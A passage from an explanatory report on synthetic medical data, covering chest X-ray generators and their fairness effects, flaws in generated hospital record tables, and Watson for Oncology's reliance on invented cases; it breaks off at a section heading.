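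Three existing classifiers then check each image. The filter keeps an image only if the predicted sex and race match the prompt and the predicted age is within seven years of the requested one. If an image fails, RoentGen-v2 generates another, up to three times, before the program discards the prompt.

The filter does not check whether the image shows the requested disease. Across five conditions, a disease classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on RoentGen-v2 images and 0.88 on real ones, so some synthetic images probably lack the finding in their label. Moroianu and colleagues call the images clinically plausible, but they report only automatic checks.

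The filter discarded 58,558 of 623,712 prompts, or 9.4%. Race accounted for 9.2 percentage points and age for 0.2, and no prompt failed on sex. Each group started with a quarter of the prompts, or 155,928, so the final counts show how many each one lost:

| Group | Real training images | Synthetic images kept | Growth | Prompts discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 45,102 | 155,728 | 3.5 times | 0.1% |
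| Black | 13,685 | 155,653 | 11 times | 0.2% |
| Hispanic | 5,521 | 155,870 | 28 times | 0.04% |
| Asian | 2,452 | 97,903 | 40 times | 37% |

Prompts for Asian patients make up 99% of those discarded. Moroianu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of real Asian images and the lack of any direct sign of race in an X-ray. The number of images explains the gap only partly at best, since the Hispanic group had only about twice as many real images but lost 58 prompts, compared with 58,025 for the Asian group. The race classifier may be worse at recognising some groups than others.

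The Asian group gained the most nominal coverage. Its effective coverage still depends on 2,452 real images and on whatever RoentGen-v2 can carry over from other patients and from Stable Diffusion's general training.

### Results at five institutions

Moroianu and colleagues compared four ways of training the same type of classifier. Three started with a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on real X-rays, synthetic X-rays or a mixture of the two. The fourth started with an untrained network and trained it first on the synthetic X-rays (pretraining), then on the real ones (fine-tuning).

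They tested the classifiers on held-out patients from the Boston hospital and on four outside collections: CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from the NIH, PadChest from Alicante in Spain and VinDr from Hanoi. The table gives AUROC averaged over eight labels, seven diseases and "No Finding":

| Test patients | Real only | Synthetic only | Mixed | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
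| Stanford (CheXpert) | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH (ChestX-ray14) | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| Alicante (PadChest) | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Hanoi (VinDr) | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Simple mixing of real and synthetic images brought no gain in Boston, where the real training images came from. It also brought none in Hanoi, the only Asian site, although the mixture had 40 synthetic images labelled Asian for every real one. The Hanoi test set, VinDr, has only 3,000 images, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. At the other three sites, mixing raised AUROC by 4 to 5%, and the benefit levelled off at about 300,000 synthetic images, roughly five for each real one.

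Pretraining on the synthetic images and then fine-tuning on the real ones worked best everywhere, though at Stanford it barely beat mixing the two. AUROC rose by an average of 6.5% in relative terms, from 0.699 to 0.744. With this method, a classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real images to match one trained on all 66,760. But the generator had learned from all 66,760, so a hospital with only 10,000 X-rays could not get the same result from its own data.

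It is unclear how much of the gain came from demographic balance, because the experiment didn't include a synthetic dataset with the original mix of patients for comparison. The classifier may have improved just because it was trained on half a million more chest X-rays. The disease mix may also have changed. Moroianu and colleagues write that they kept the prevalence of disease the same, yet they class only 17% of the synthetic images as normal, while 51% of the real training images are labeled "No Finding". If both figures use the same definition, the pretraining images included a much higher proportion of sick patients than the real ones, which could have helped the classifier with every group.

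### Subgroups behind the averages

Moroianu and colleagues also compared subgroups defined by sex and race or by sex and age. They measured the fairness gap in AUROC and the underdiagnosis gap, which is the difference between subgroups in how often the classifier reports "No Finding" for patients who have a finding.

| Test patients | Subgroups | Fairness gap, before → after | Underdiagnosis gap, before → after |
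|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Sex and race | 0.149 → 0.149 | 0.260 → 0.210 |
| Stanford | Sex and race | 0.051 → 0.038 | 0.123 → 0.099 |
| Boston | Sex and age | 0.110 → 0.104 | 0.614 → 0.519 |
| Stanford | Sex and age | 0.114 → 0.085 | 0.434 → 0.346 |
| NIH | Sex and age | 0.210 → 0.168 | 0.349 → 0.269 |
| Alicante | Sex and age | 0.295 → 0.315 | 0.603 → 0.490 |

("Before" is the classifier trained on real images only, and "after" is the one pretrained on synthetic images.)

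The underdiagnosis gap fell in all six comparisons, by 19.3% on average. This is the strongest evidence that the method makes classifiers fairer. At Stanford and Alicante, the 95% confidence intervals for the sex-and-age gap do not overlap. Large differences remain, such as in Boston, where the share of sick patients who receive a false "No Finding" differs by 52 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served sex-and-age subgroups.

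The AUROC results are more mixed. The fairness gap shrank by a reported average of 16.0% across the four comparisons outside Boston, but that average includes a 6.8% increase at Alicante. All eight subgroups at Alicante improved, and the gap widened because the best-served subgroup gained more than the worst-served one. The increase could be due to chance, because the confidence intervals before and after overlap, as they do for some of the reductions elsewhere.

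In Boston, the sex-and-race gap did not change. Seven of the eight subgroups improved significantly. The exception was Asian women, who were one of the two smallest groups in the real training data and so among those with the most to gain.

The Boston test was too small to establish that this is false coverage. The supplement to *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* lists only 166 Boston test images of Asian women. Pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, appears in 2.6% of all the Boston test images. At that rate, about four of the 166 would show it, and a score based on four cases can change a lot by chance. At Stanford, which had 886 test images of Asian women, the same classifier did improve significantly for them. Pretraining therefore probably helps Asian women too, but every other sex-and-race group at Stanford also improved, so the gain may not have come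 from the synthetic images labelled Asian.

### What the filter selects

After filtering, the classifiers agree with the label of every synthetic image, which is not true of real images. The race classifier agreed with the recorded race on 95% of real validation images, and with the label on 98% of RoentGen-v2's images before any filtering. (The supplement's text gives 95% for both, but its table and the main paper give 98% for the synthetic images.) If the classifier misreads a real patient's X-ray, the filtered dataset can't contain a close counterpart, because the filter would reject any image that the classifier misread in the same way.

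The age check is also strict. Its seven-year limit equals one standard deviation of the age classifier's error on real X-rays. If those errors follow a bell curve, about a third of real patients would fail on a single try, including many who look old or young for their age.

The filter may therefore favour typical-looking members of each group and leave out some of the real variety within it. This is an inference, because Moroianu and colleagues do not compare the images that passed with those that failed, or train a classifier on unfiltered images.

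If the inference is right, it applies most strongly to Asian patients. They contributed only 14 of the 1,295 validation images, so RoentGen-v2 could have failed on all of them and still reached an accuracy of almost 99%. The discarded prompts are more informative. Because 37% of Asian prompts failed all four attempts, between 22% and 63% must have passed on the first. The lower figure assumes that every prompt had the same chance each time, and the higher assumes that some prompts could never pass. The classifier therefore accepted many of the 97,903 Asian images only on the second, third or fourth attempt.

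It is also unclear what the race classifier responds to. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), the team behind the chest CT experiments, also built a rival X-ray generator. Their paper, *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, warns that such a classifier may pick up traces of scanners, imaging protocols, disease rates or treatment patterns that happen to differ between groups in the dataset. A filter based on it could select X-rays that look as if they came from a particular machine.

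The CompDiff study comes closest to directly testing the inference. It compares CompDiff with RoentGen-v2, retrained on MIMIC-CXR, and with FairDiffusion, which gives more weight in training to groups whose images the model generates poorly. RoentGen-v2 and FairDiffusion receive age, sex and race in the text prompt, whereas CompDiff encodes each separately.

To measure variety, the researchers drew a neighbourhood around each real test image, reaching to its tenth-nearest real neighbour in a network's internal representation, and counted how many neighbourhoods contained at least one synthetic image. Two radiologists rated realism from 1 to 5 without knowing the source of each image. They rated only images for combinations of age, sex and race that the researchers had removed from the training data.

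| Generator | Race classifier agrees | Real neighbourhoods reached | Realism (removed groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoentGen-v2, retrained | 98% | 8.4% | 2.36 |
| FairDiffusion | 97% | 9.9% | 4.13 |
| CompDiff | 95% | 13.9% | 4.17 |

The generator with the highest accuracy on the race classifier reached the fewest neighbourhoods, and the one with the lowest accuracy reached the most. This fits the inference, but only three generators were compared, and the differences in race accuracy may be due to chance. RoentGen-v2 scored highest on recall, another measure of variety, though scattered, unrealistic images can also raise recall.

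All three neighbourhood figures are very low. A second sample of real X-rays, equally large and from the same population, would miss a neighbourhood only if the ten images nearest its centre all came from the first sample. The chance of that is about (1/2)^10, or 0.1%, so the second sample would reach roughly 99.9% of neighbourhoods. The generators may be leaving out many kinds of patient, or all their images may share a slight flaw in texture that puts them outside the neighbourhoods even when the anatomy is right.

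Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a different filter from RoentGen-v2's. They generated four times as many images as they needed with RoentGen-v2 and kept the best quarter, judged by demographic agreement and closeness to real images. In all 12 removed groups with enough data, CompDiff or a variant of it still came closer to the real patients than the filtered images did, so filtering did not make up for the generator's weaknesses.

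In one comparison, adding demographics to the prompt raised the Fréchet Inception Distance, an automatic score of how far synthetic images are from real ones, from 70.9 to 94.5. Prompt length probably doesn't explain the increase, since almost none of the prompts was too long for the model. The researchers suggest instead that demographic and clinical details compete within the model's encoding of the text.

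Results from the retrained RoentGen-v2 may understate the quality of the original. Ibrahim and colleagues set the model to follow the prompt more closely than Moroianu and colleagues did, which usually makes the images less varied. The low realism score applies to groups that were absent from its training data. FairDiffusion scored 4.13 with the same kind of prompt, so the prompt format cannot fully explain the low score. Radiology Today describes a study in the March 2026 issue of the journal *Radiology* in which radiologists could not easily tell real X-rays from AI-generated ones, including some from the original RoentGen.

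Synthetic X-rays also seem to need less realism to train a classifier than to convince a radiologist. Classifiers trained only on CompDiff's images had an AUROC just 0.011 higher in Boston, and 0.009 higher at Stanford, than those trained only on RoentGen-v2's. The skin images that dermatologists could not read were apparently useful in training too.

### Whether balance was the cause

The chest CT study does separate the effect of balance from that of volume. Ibrahim and colleagues pretrained one classifier on their 40,000 balanced synthetic slices and another on 58,499 synthetic slices with the same mix of patients as the real training set. After fine-tuning on real slices, the balanced classifier's average score was about 0.12 higher, however many real slices they used. The unbalanced classifier never matched one trained only on the full real set. The generator had probably learned from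 the test images, but this affects both classifiers, so the comparison is more trustworthy than either score.

Balance helped in that study even though the age classifier identified the requested age band only about a third of the time. One explanation is that the balanced slices included equal numbers of sick and healthy patients for each requested sex and age. A classifier trained on them would learn not to use signs of age or sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis, even if the slices depicted old age poorly. The eight versions of each report in RoentGen-v2's dataset could work in the same way. If so, balancing can make a classifier fairer without teaching it anything new about how disease looks in Asian women.

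How the data were combined also mattered. When Ibrahim and colleagues mixed the balanced slices with only 500 real ones, the classifier did worse than one trained on the full real set, and mixing began to do better only at around 20,000 real slices. With 40,000, it worked almost as well as with all 58,499. In the CompDiff study, mixing gave no consistent advantage, so pretraining has the better record in all three studies.

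*Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (2026) reports smaller demographic gaps with very little demographic balancing. Rehman, Chen and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to CheXpert by training about 2.4 million added parameters and leaving the original 860 million unchanged. They generated about 84,000 X-rays, 6,000 for each disease label, with prompts such as "Chest X-ray of a patient showing Pneumonia". Only about 10% of the images have demographic information, so the dataset is balanced by disease but not by race.

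As the synthetic share of the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the average AUROC of one classifier design rose from 0.911 to 0.932. The gap between racial groups fell from 0.062 to 0.010, and the gap between the sexes from 0.030 to 0.003. On chest X-rays, Ktena and colleagues likewise narrowed the gap between the sexes without conditioning on sex. Both results suggest that synthetic images can reduce a gap for reasons other than better representation of the disadvantaged group.

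A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better care for anyone. Rehman and colleagues also compare their classifiers with other designs, including one called MedCLIP:

| Patients | MedCLIP | Rehman and colleagues' ResNet50 design |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.958 | 0.895 |
| Black | 0.925 | 0.888 |
| White | 0.904 | 0.902 |
| Gap | 0.054 | 0.014 |

The paper's classifier has a smaller gap between the three racial groups than MedCLIP, but it scores lower for all three, with the largest drop for Asian patients. It also scores lower for both sexes and in all four age bands. The comparison does not separate the effects of design from those of training data. The paper also does not identify the test images behind these scores, which are higher than the same design achieved on any of the real collections in the main results.

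### An illusion of objectivity

Stéphanie Baggio, a researcher at the universities of Lausanne and Bern, opposes this use of synthetic patients. Baggio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, argues that generators learn from records that already underrepresent some populations and reflect unequal treatment. The generators may reproduce or amplify these biases, which are hard to detect because nobody can trace how a neural network creates a patient. The resulting dataset looks fairer than the original, which creates an "illusion of objectivity". Doctors and researchers may then believe they have solved underrepresentation and do less to remove the barriers that keep people out of research.

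Baggio also objects that patients who consent to the use of their data may not expect a generator to use it to portray other people. In RoentGen-v2's dataset, for example, a report about one White man is used to generate seven other patients of different sex or race, and real people in those groups had no say in how the dataset depicts them.

Baggio also answers the objection that statisticians have long filled in missing values with estimates. She replies that researchers have studied those methods for decades, routinely check how much their conclusions depend on them, and use them to fill gaps in the records of real participants. Another objection is that we can't know a generator amplifies bias if nobody can see inside it. She accepts this but considers the uncertainty itself an ethical problem, because a wrong guess can lead to misdiagnosis.

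The X-ray results count against the broadest version of her argument about bias. Pretraining on RoentGen-v2's images reduced the underdiagnosis gap in every comparison, and no subgroup had a significant loss. The results also show that opacity is less of an obstacle than she suggests. Researchers can measure how a classifier trained on synthetic images performs on real patients without knowing how the generator makes those images. But they need enough real patients from the group they are testing, and Boston's 166 images of Asian women were too few.

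Baggio also doubts that generators can depict patterns missing from their source data. She cites a study of weather models that could not predict strong tropical cyclones after training only on weak ones, and acknowledges that the question has had too little study in healthcare. The CompDiff experiments now offer some evidence, most of it against her view. With no Asian women over 80 in its training data, CompDiff could still combine what it had learned separately about old age, women and Asian patients. Radiologists rated its images of groups removed from the training data 4.17 out of 5, compared with 4.92 for real images. But the hospital had other patients of every age, sex and race for the model to learn from. Baggio is mainly concerned with people who never reach the hospital, or who arrive with more advanced disease, and they may differ in ways that no combination of its existing patients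 would capture.

She predicts that synthetic data will displace recruitment, but neither her article nor the X-ray studies measure whether it does. Ibrahim and colleagues make the kind of claim that worries her. In their CT study, they conclude that a single institution with a few hundred labelled minority slices can train and audit a fair classifier "without requiring the large multi-site cohort", but they used a generator trained on 62,829 real slices.

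The same team is more careful in the CompDiff paper, where Ibrahim and colleagues write that real patients remain necessary for final validation. When they tested a classifier on Asian women aged 60 to 80, 51 real images gave an AUROC of 0.878 and synthetic images gave 0.777. A larger set of 211 real images gave 0.783, so the synthetic estimate was much closer, but they needed the larger real set to find that out.

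## Hospital records: impossible patients and missing subgroups in generated tables

A radiologist can look at a synthetic X-ray and judge whether the anatomy is right. Faults in a generated table of hospital records are harder to see, because every value in a row can be normal while the row as a whole describes a patient who could not exist.

A generated row may list chemotherapy in 2019 for a cancer first diagnosed in 2021, or describe a pregnant woman of 71. Its laboratory values may also contradict each other. Neutrophils and lymphocytes are both white blood cells, so their counts cannot together exceed the total white cell count. A row with 5.5 billion neutrophils, 2.5 billion lymphocytes and 7 billion white cells per litre breaks that rule, although each figure is within the usual adult range.

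### Why checks of columns and correlations miss impossible rows

The simplest automatic checks test each column separately. They check whether every value lies within the range of the real data, or whether the column's average and spread match those of the real data. They cannot detect a pregnant 71-year-old, because the age and the pregnancy entry are each ordinary on their own.

Correlation checks compare two columns, but they reduce each pair to one number for the whole table. Suppose a table holds 10,000 women with an average age of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 years, and the 300 who are pregnant have an average age of 30. The correlation between age and pregnancy is −0.18. Swapping the pregnancy entries of ten pregnant 30-year-olds with those of ten 71-year-olds who are not pregnant leaves the averages and ranges of both columns unchanged and moves the correlation only to −0.16.

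Checking every pair of values in each row would still miss some impossible rows. In the blood count above, 5.5 billion neutrophils are possible with a total of 7 billion if there are few lymphocytes. 2.5 billion lymphocytes are possible with that total if there are fewer neutrophils, and the two counts are possible together if the total is higher. Only all three together are impossible. To catch such rows, someone with medical knowledge has to write down the rule, and a program has to apply it to each row. Some scorecards for synthetic data treat such rules as a separate criterion.

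### Clinical compliance in a gestational diabetes study

In *Enhancing Early Prediction of Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Through Data Augmentation and Feature Guidance*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the records of 8,214 women at one maternity hospital in Huizhou, China, to try to predict gestational diabetes, which begins during pregnancy, from early blood tests. About 19% of the women developed it. To balance the classes, they generated additional records of women with the disease using CTGAN and TVAE, a GAN and a variational autoencoder designed for tables.

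The reported clinical compliance rates are 0.979 for TVAE and 0.906 for CTGAN. These rates measure whether each variable falls within a clinically acceptable range, checking one column at a time. They could be shares of whole rows or of individual values. If they are shares of individual values, and errors occur independently across the 36 variables, only 47% of TVAE's rows (0.979^36) and 3% of CTGAN's have every value in range. Errors probably cluster in certain rows, which would make both percentages higher.

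The second check compared correlations between pairs of variables. TVAE's correlations differed from the real ones by 0.033 on average, and CTGAN's by 0.062. The hospital's data include total white cells, neutrophils and lymphocytes, so an impossible blood count like the one above could pass both checks.

Senior obstetricians also rated the plausibility of real and synthetic samples from 1 to 4, without knowing which were real. TVAE's samples scored higher on average than CTGAN's, and the doctors found them hard to tell from real ones. But Chen and colleagues do not report the scores or the number of samples, and a small review can easily miss an uncommon fault. A doctor who reads 50 rows has about a 60% chance of seeing no example of a fault that affects one row in a hundred.

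The researchers divided the real patients into two datasets and used each in turn for training and testing. The test data were therefore real but came from the same hospital. The table shows results for their preferred type of classifier, a random forest, when they trained it on the larger dataset:

| Training data | Sensitivity | Share of positive predictions that were correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
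| Real only | 36% | 96% | 0.879 |
| Real and SMOTE | 74% | 61% | 0.892 |
| Real and CTGAN | 62% | 60% | 0.841 |
| Real and TVAE | 76% | 59% | 0.887 |

TVAE more than doubled sensitivity, but many more of the positive predictions were wrong. Adding sick patients to a training set makes a classifier more likely to predict disease, and developers can get a similar trade-off by lowering the original classifier's threshold for predicting disease. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, hardly changed. SMOTE gave a higher AUROC than TVAE in 12 of the 18 combinations of classifier, variables and training set.

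### Five versions of the same diabetic population

Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues (2026) examined more than columns and correlations in *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort*. They used records of 908,673 adults with diabetes from the public health system of Andalusia in Spain. Each record gives the patient's sex and a sequence of visits, with age and diagnoses at each. Their generator combines an autoencoder with the adversarial training of a GAN, and each run produced 800,000 synthetic patients. The researchers ran it five times on the same training data with different random seeds to produce five replicas of the population. They also repeated the process on different training samples.

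They had to discard an average of 12.4% of the synthetic patients. These included 7.8% with no diagnosis of diabetes, although every real patient had one, and 1.9% with no recorded sex. Before predicting kidney disease, they removed another 1.3% whose ages did not rise in order and 1.4% who had kidney disease before diabetes. Patients in the last group are medically possible but no use for predicting which people with diabetes will later develop kidney disease.

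The remaining records did well on standard fidelity scores, with most medians above 0.9 out of 1. Pairs of rare diseases had the lowest correlation scores, and the generator sometimes reversed the sign of their correlation.

Ortuño and colleagues then checked whether the replicas reproduced a known clinical pattern. In the real data, women receive more diagnoses per person than men in early adulthood, men receive more between about 45 and 65, and women receive more again in later life. Some replicas reproduced this pattern, but one showed it with a delay and another fluctuated erratically. The researchers measured the mismatch with dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two curves even if one lags behind the other, and gives a distance of zero for a perfect match.

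Replica 4 had the best score of the five for associations between variables, 0.971, but it was also furthest from the real pattern, at a distance of 0.64. Replica 0 had almost the same association score, 0.970, and was the closest, at 0.25. Even that is a large distance, since different samples of the real data were only about 0.01 apart. (Those samples shared most of their patients, so 0.01 understates the ordinary variation between samples.)

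The synthetic patients were still useful for prediction. A model trained only on synthetic records predicted kidney disease in real patients from the same database with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.73 for a model trained on real records. Ortuño and colleagues note that this 4.1% drop is within a suggested limit of 5%. But guessing scores 0.5, so the model trained on synthetic records lost 13% of the other model's advantage over guessing (0.03 out of 0.23). Adding synthetic records to the real ones did not improve predictions, which the researchers attribute to the size of the real dataset.

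The prediction test did not reveal the faulty trajectories either. All five replicas gave similar results, so a kidney model trained on replica 4 would look acceptable, but someone who used the same replica to study how illness differs between women and men could reach false conclusions.

### Clinical unit tests

Ortuño and colleagues recommend what they call clinical unit testing. In software, a unit test checks that one part of a program gives a known correct answer. A clinical unit test checks whether synthetic patients reproduce a known medical fact, such as the higher rate of diagnoses in middle-aged men. The researchers advise developers to generate several replicas, run these tests and a bias audit on each, and discard any that behave implausibly, even if their fidelity scores are high.

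The method needs a correct answer to compare with. Ortuño and colleagues could calculate theirs from more than 900,000 patients, but a hospital with 20 women over 80 would have to rely on published research or its doctors' experience. Replicas are also slow to produce, with each taking more than 85 hours. Passing one test reveals little about untested facts, and the researchers accept that checking every biomedical property is impractical.

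The generator's relative error rose substantially for rare diagnoses, those affecting fewer than 5% of patients. In this training set, 5% is about 36,000 people, which would be a very large sample in most medical research. Generators can therefore misrepresent a condition even when the real data contain plenty of information about it. Ortuño and colleagues attribute this to the generator's tendency to reproduce common, regular patterns. It did worst on neuropsychiatric conditions in men and rare cancers in women.

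### Subgroups that generators lose or inflate

The Andalusian generator also produced too many women in most runs. Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedEqualizer*, measured such shifts for much smaller groups. They trained three GAN-based generators, MedGAN, HealthGAN and CTGAN, on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. For each subgroup they calculated

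log disparity = log(p_s / p_r),

where p_s is the subgroup's share of the synthetic data and p_r is its share of the real data. Zero means that the shares are equal. If a group makes up 2% of the real patients and 1% of the synthetic ones, its log disparity is log(0.5), or −0.69. A group that doubles its share scores +0.69.

Salarian and colleagues count a group as adequately represented if the ratio p_s/p_r is between 0.9 and about 1.11. A group is highly underrepresented below 0.8 and highly overrepresented above 1.25. They defined subgroups by survival, race, age and sex, and each generator distorted different ones:

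| Generator | Examples of groups it lost | Examples of groups it inflated |
|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | Asian patients over 65 who died | Black women who died, aged up to 45 or 66–80 |
| HealthGAN | Black patients who died | White women aged 66–80 who survived |
| CTGAN | White patients who survived, especially older women | Black men who died, Asian patients who died |

(The paper's account of HealthGAN is inconsistent, because it also describes the share of Black men who died as fairly proportionate.)

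HealthGAN and CTGAN were trained on the same patients but distorted deaths among Black men in opposite directions, so the generators must have caused the distortion, not the hospital's records. A mortality model trained on CTGAN's synthetic patients could overestimate the risk for Black men, while one trained on HealthGAN's could underestimate it.

To correct the shares, MedEqualizer first finds every combination of sex, race and age with fewer than 150 real patients and adds synthetic patients to bring each group up to 150. CTGAN is trained on the whole dataset and can generate patients for a chosen group. MedGAN and HealthGAN cannot, so the researchers train a separate model on each small group alone. One filter removes records that look unusual compared with the real dataset, and another rejects batches that a simple classifier can tell from real patients. The researchers then train the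 same type of generator on the enlarged dataset to produce the final synthetic population.

| Generator | Highly underrepresented groups, before → after | Adequately represented groups, before → after | Highly overrepresented groups, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 25 → 12 | 31 → 44 | 17 → 14 |
| HealthGAN | 24 → 13 | 25 → 47 | 26 → 15 |
| CTGAN | 21 → 16 | 22 → 31 | 32 → 26 |

(The paper also gives HealthGAN's number of adequately represented groups after correction as 38.)

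The two outcomes, five racial categories, four age bands and two sexes make 80 possible groups. MedEqualizer improved all three generators, but many groups remained outside the adequate range. Some may be outside it by chance. If a group has 30 real patients and the synthetic dataset is as large as the real one, even a perfect generator would miss the adequate range about half the time.

Log disparity measures only nominal coverage, so a group could reach a log disparity of zero even if every synthetic patient in it were impossible. A group of 40 real patients gets 110 synthetic ones, and with MedGAN or HealthGAN all 110 come from a model trained on those 40 people. The first filter may make the group less distinctive, because what counts as unusual depends on a dataset that is 71% White. Salarian and colleagues did not test a prediction model or ask clinicians to review the records, and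 they compared the results only with the original hospital's data. They present MedEqualizer as a tool for studying fairness and warn against using its output for clinical decisions without validation.

### Fidelity or sample size

If implausible replicas can train useful models, synthetic records may help simply by adding more data. Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data*, examined this with 13 health datasets. They drew 50 or 350 real records from each and added between 5 and 10,000 synthetic ones. Four generators learned only from the small sample, and three were pretrained language models. The test data were 10,000 real records per dataset, but they came from the same sources as the training data.

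The benefit depended on the classifier. LightGBM builds a series of decision trees from the training data. TabPFN is a neural network already trained on many artificial tables, and it needs no further training for a new one.

| Classifier | Gain in AUROC with 50 real records | Gain in AUROC with 350 real records |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, with records from language models | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| TabPFN, with the best augmentation | 0.009 (not significant) | 0.001 (not significant) |

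The researchers then replaced the synthetic records with copies of real ones picked at random. For TabPFN, the copies worked as well as records from any generator. Since copies contain no new patients, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from sample size, not from new patterns. They recommend TabPFN with copied records for small datasets.

This conclusion is less secure for LightGBM, because the comparison with copies covered only TabPFN, which gained little. LightGBM gained much more, and its AUROC was higher with records from language models than with records from the other generators, by 0.021 with 50 real records and 0.011 with 350. The language models may have contributed outside knowledge, as external-source augmentation is meant to do. Sample size could still explain part of the gain, because LightGBM by default requires at least 20 records in each final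 branch and so can hardly divide a set of 50.

Other results also suggest that generated records can sometimes help more than copies of real ones. In *Data-augmented machine learning refines the effective-concentration estimate for eculizumab in complement-mediated diseases*, synthetic patients gave a modest benefit beyond resampling in tests on real patients who were not in the generator's training data. In *Improving cognitive impairment classification in Alzheimer's disease using tabular diffusion augmentation*, a diffusion model for tables gave a larger gain, raising the best network's cross-validated AUROC from 0.738 to 0.781. The patients came from ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. ADNI was also the smallest dataset in *A novel pipeline for realistic synthetic longitudinal EHR data generation*, and the one that study's generator reproduced least accurately. The two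 ADNI studies used different generators, but together they suggest that synthetic records may help most where they are least faithful.

*Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples* (2025) found that augmentation improved predictions in datasets with fewer records, lower initial accuracy, categorical variables with many possible values, and more balanced outcomes. But developers often use augmentation to correct imbalanced outcomes, where this finding suggests it helps less. *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, a review of 37 studies, found that augmentation was the most common use of synthetic tables and that the resulting datasets often had equal numbers in each class.

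### Records that are not separate patients

Even real records can overstate coverage. *Calibration-Aware Conditional Synthetic Augmentation under Explicit Feasibility Constraints* (Saba, Saeed and Candelieri, 2026) uses 50,000 records to predict miscarriage risk. The records are repeated measurements from mobile phones and health sensors, and the file does not identify the women, so nobody can tell how many took part.

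If each woman contributes m records with a correlation of ρ between them, n records estimate an average about as precisely as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If 500 women had each supplied 100 records with a correlation of 0.5, the 50,000 rows would give about the same precision as 990 independent records.

Saba and colleagues split the data by row, so measurements from one woman could appear in both the training and test sets. A model may then score well partly because it was trained on data from the same women. The test records were real, but they came from the same file as the training data. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, recommends dividing patients into training and test groups before fitting a generator, which is impossible here without a way to tell which rows belong to the same patient.

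The researchers trained a GAN and added 4,000 synthetic records to about 24,000 real ones. Before repair, 87.5% of the generated rows broke at least one rule about numerical ranges or categories. Some of these faults may have been technical, because the network represents each category as a set of numbers that must add up to one. The program then moved out-of-range numbers to the nearest permitted value and converted each category to a valid choice. Every repaired row would pass a range check like the one in the gestational diabetes study, but its values would not necessarily fit together any better.

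Adding synthetic records left the AUROC unchanged at 0.641. It made the predicted risks match the observed frequencies more closely, but a standard correction fitted to real data alone gave nearly the same improvement. Saba and colleagues describe the synthetic records as a mild regulariser and do not consider the model ready for clinical use.

*Synthetic data supports cancer survival model transfer* summarizes a 2026 study in which Jang, Kwon, Kim and colleagues used synthetic data to develop colorectal cancer survival models. In external validation, the models performed poorly in most settings without adaptation. The summary suggests that synthetic data may still help transfer a model to a new hospital if the hospital has some data from real patients for adapting and testing it.

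## Invented patients: from Watson for Oncology to language models

A cancer specialist who invents a patient will seldom describe an implausible one, such as a pregnant 71-year-old or someone whose total white cell count is lower than the sum of its component counts. But whoever invents patients also decides which kinds to include and how doctors should treat them, so a set of believable cases can still misrepresent the people a model will serve.

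IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, learned largely from invented cases. A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, and Watson sorted possible treatments into recommended (green), for consideration (orange) and not recommended (red). Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a New York hospital, agreed in 2012 to train it. By 2018, IBM said 230 hospitals were using its cancer products.

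### How Watson learned to treat cancer

Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a September 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, describes how Watson was trained. Its recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, and it searched the medical literature only for articles to display beside them. STAT's reporters watched three oncologists and five IBM engineers work through the treatment of bladder cancer. For patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, the doctors had little evidence to go on but still had to rate each option by colour. Watson learned from these preferences rather than from how long patients lived after each treatment.

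A second investigation, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), draws on two presentations that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, gave in June and July 2017. According to the slides, the training cases were synthetic, meaning that doctors and engineers had made them up, and one or two doctors supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer. The slides list the number of cases for eight cancers, from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer. IBM chose these numbers "without statistical input".

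A set of 106 cases can cover at most 106 combinations of circumstances. Suppose the right treatment for ovarian cancer depends on four stages, three age bands, three kinds of earlier treatment, whether the kidneys work normally and whether the tumour has a certain mutation. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations, so at least 38 would have no example, even if every case had a different combination.

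The 635 lung cancer cases also provide less information than 635 independent opinions would, because one or two doctors judged them all. The formula for repeated measurements from the same patient also applies here. If two doctors judged half the cases each, and the correlation between judgements by the same doctor was only 0.1, the 635 cases would provide about as much information on how oncologists in general treat lung cancer as 19 independent opinions.

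IBM's customers had a different impression. A senior IBM executive said in 2018 that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, the head of chest cancer care told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) notes that IBM was still saying that the training data came from real patients after STAT obtained the documents.

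### Unsafe recommendations and the replies

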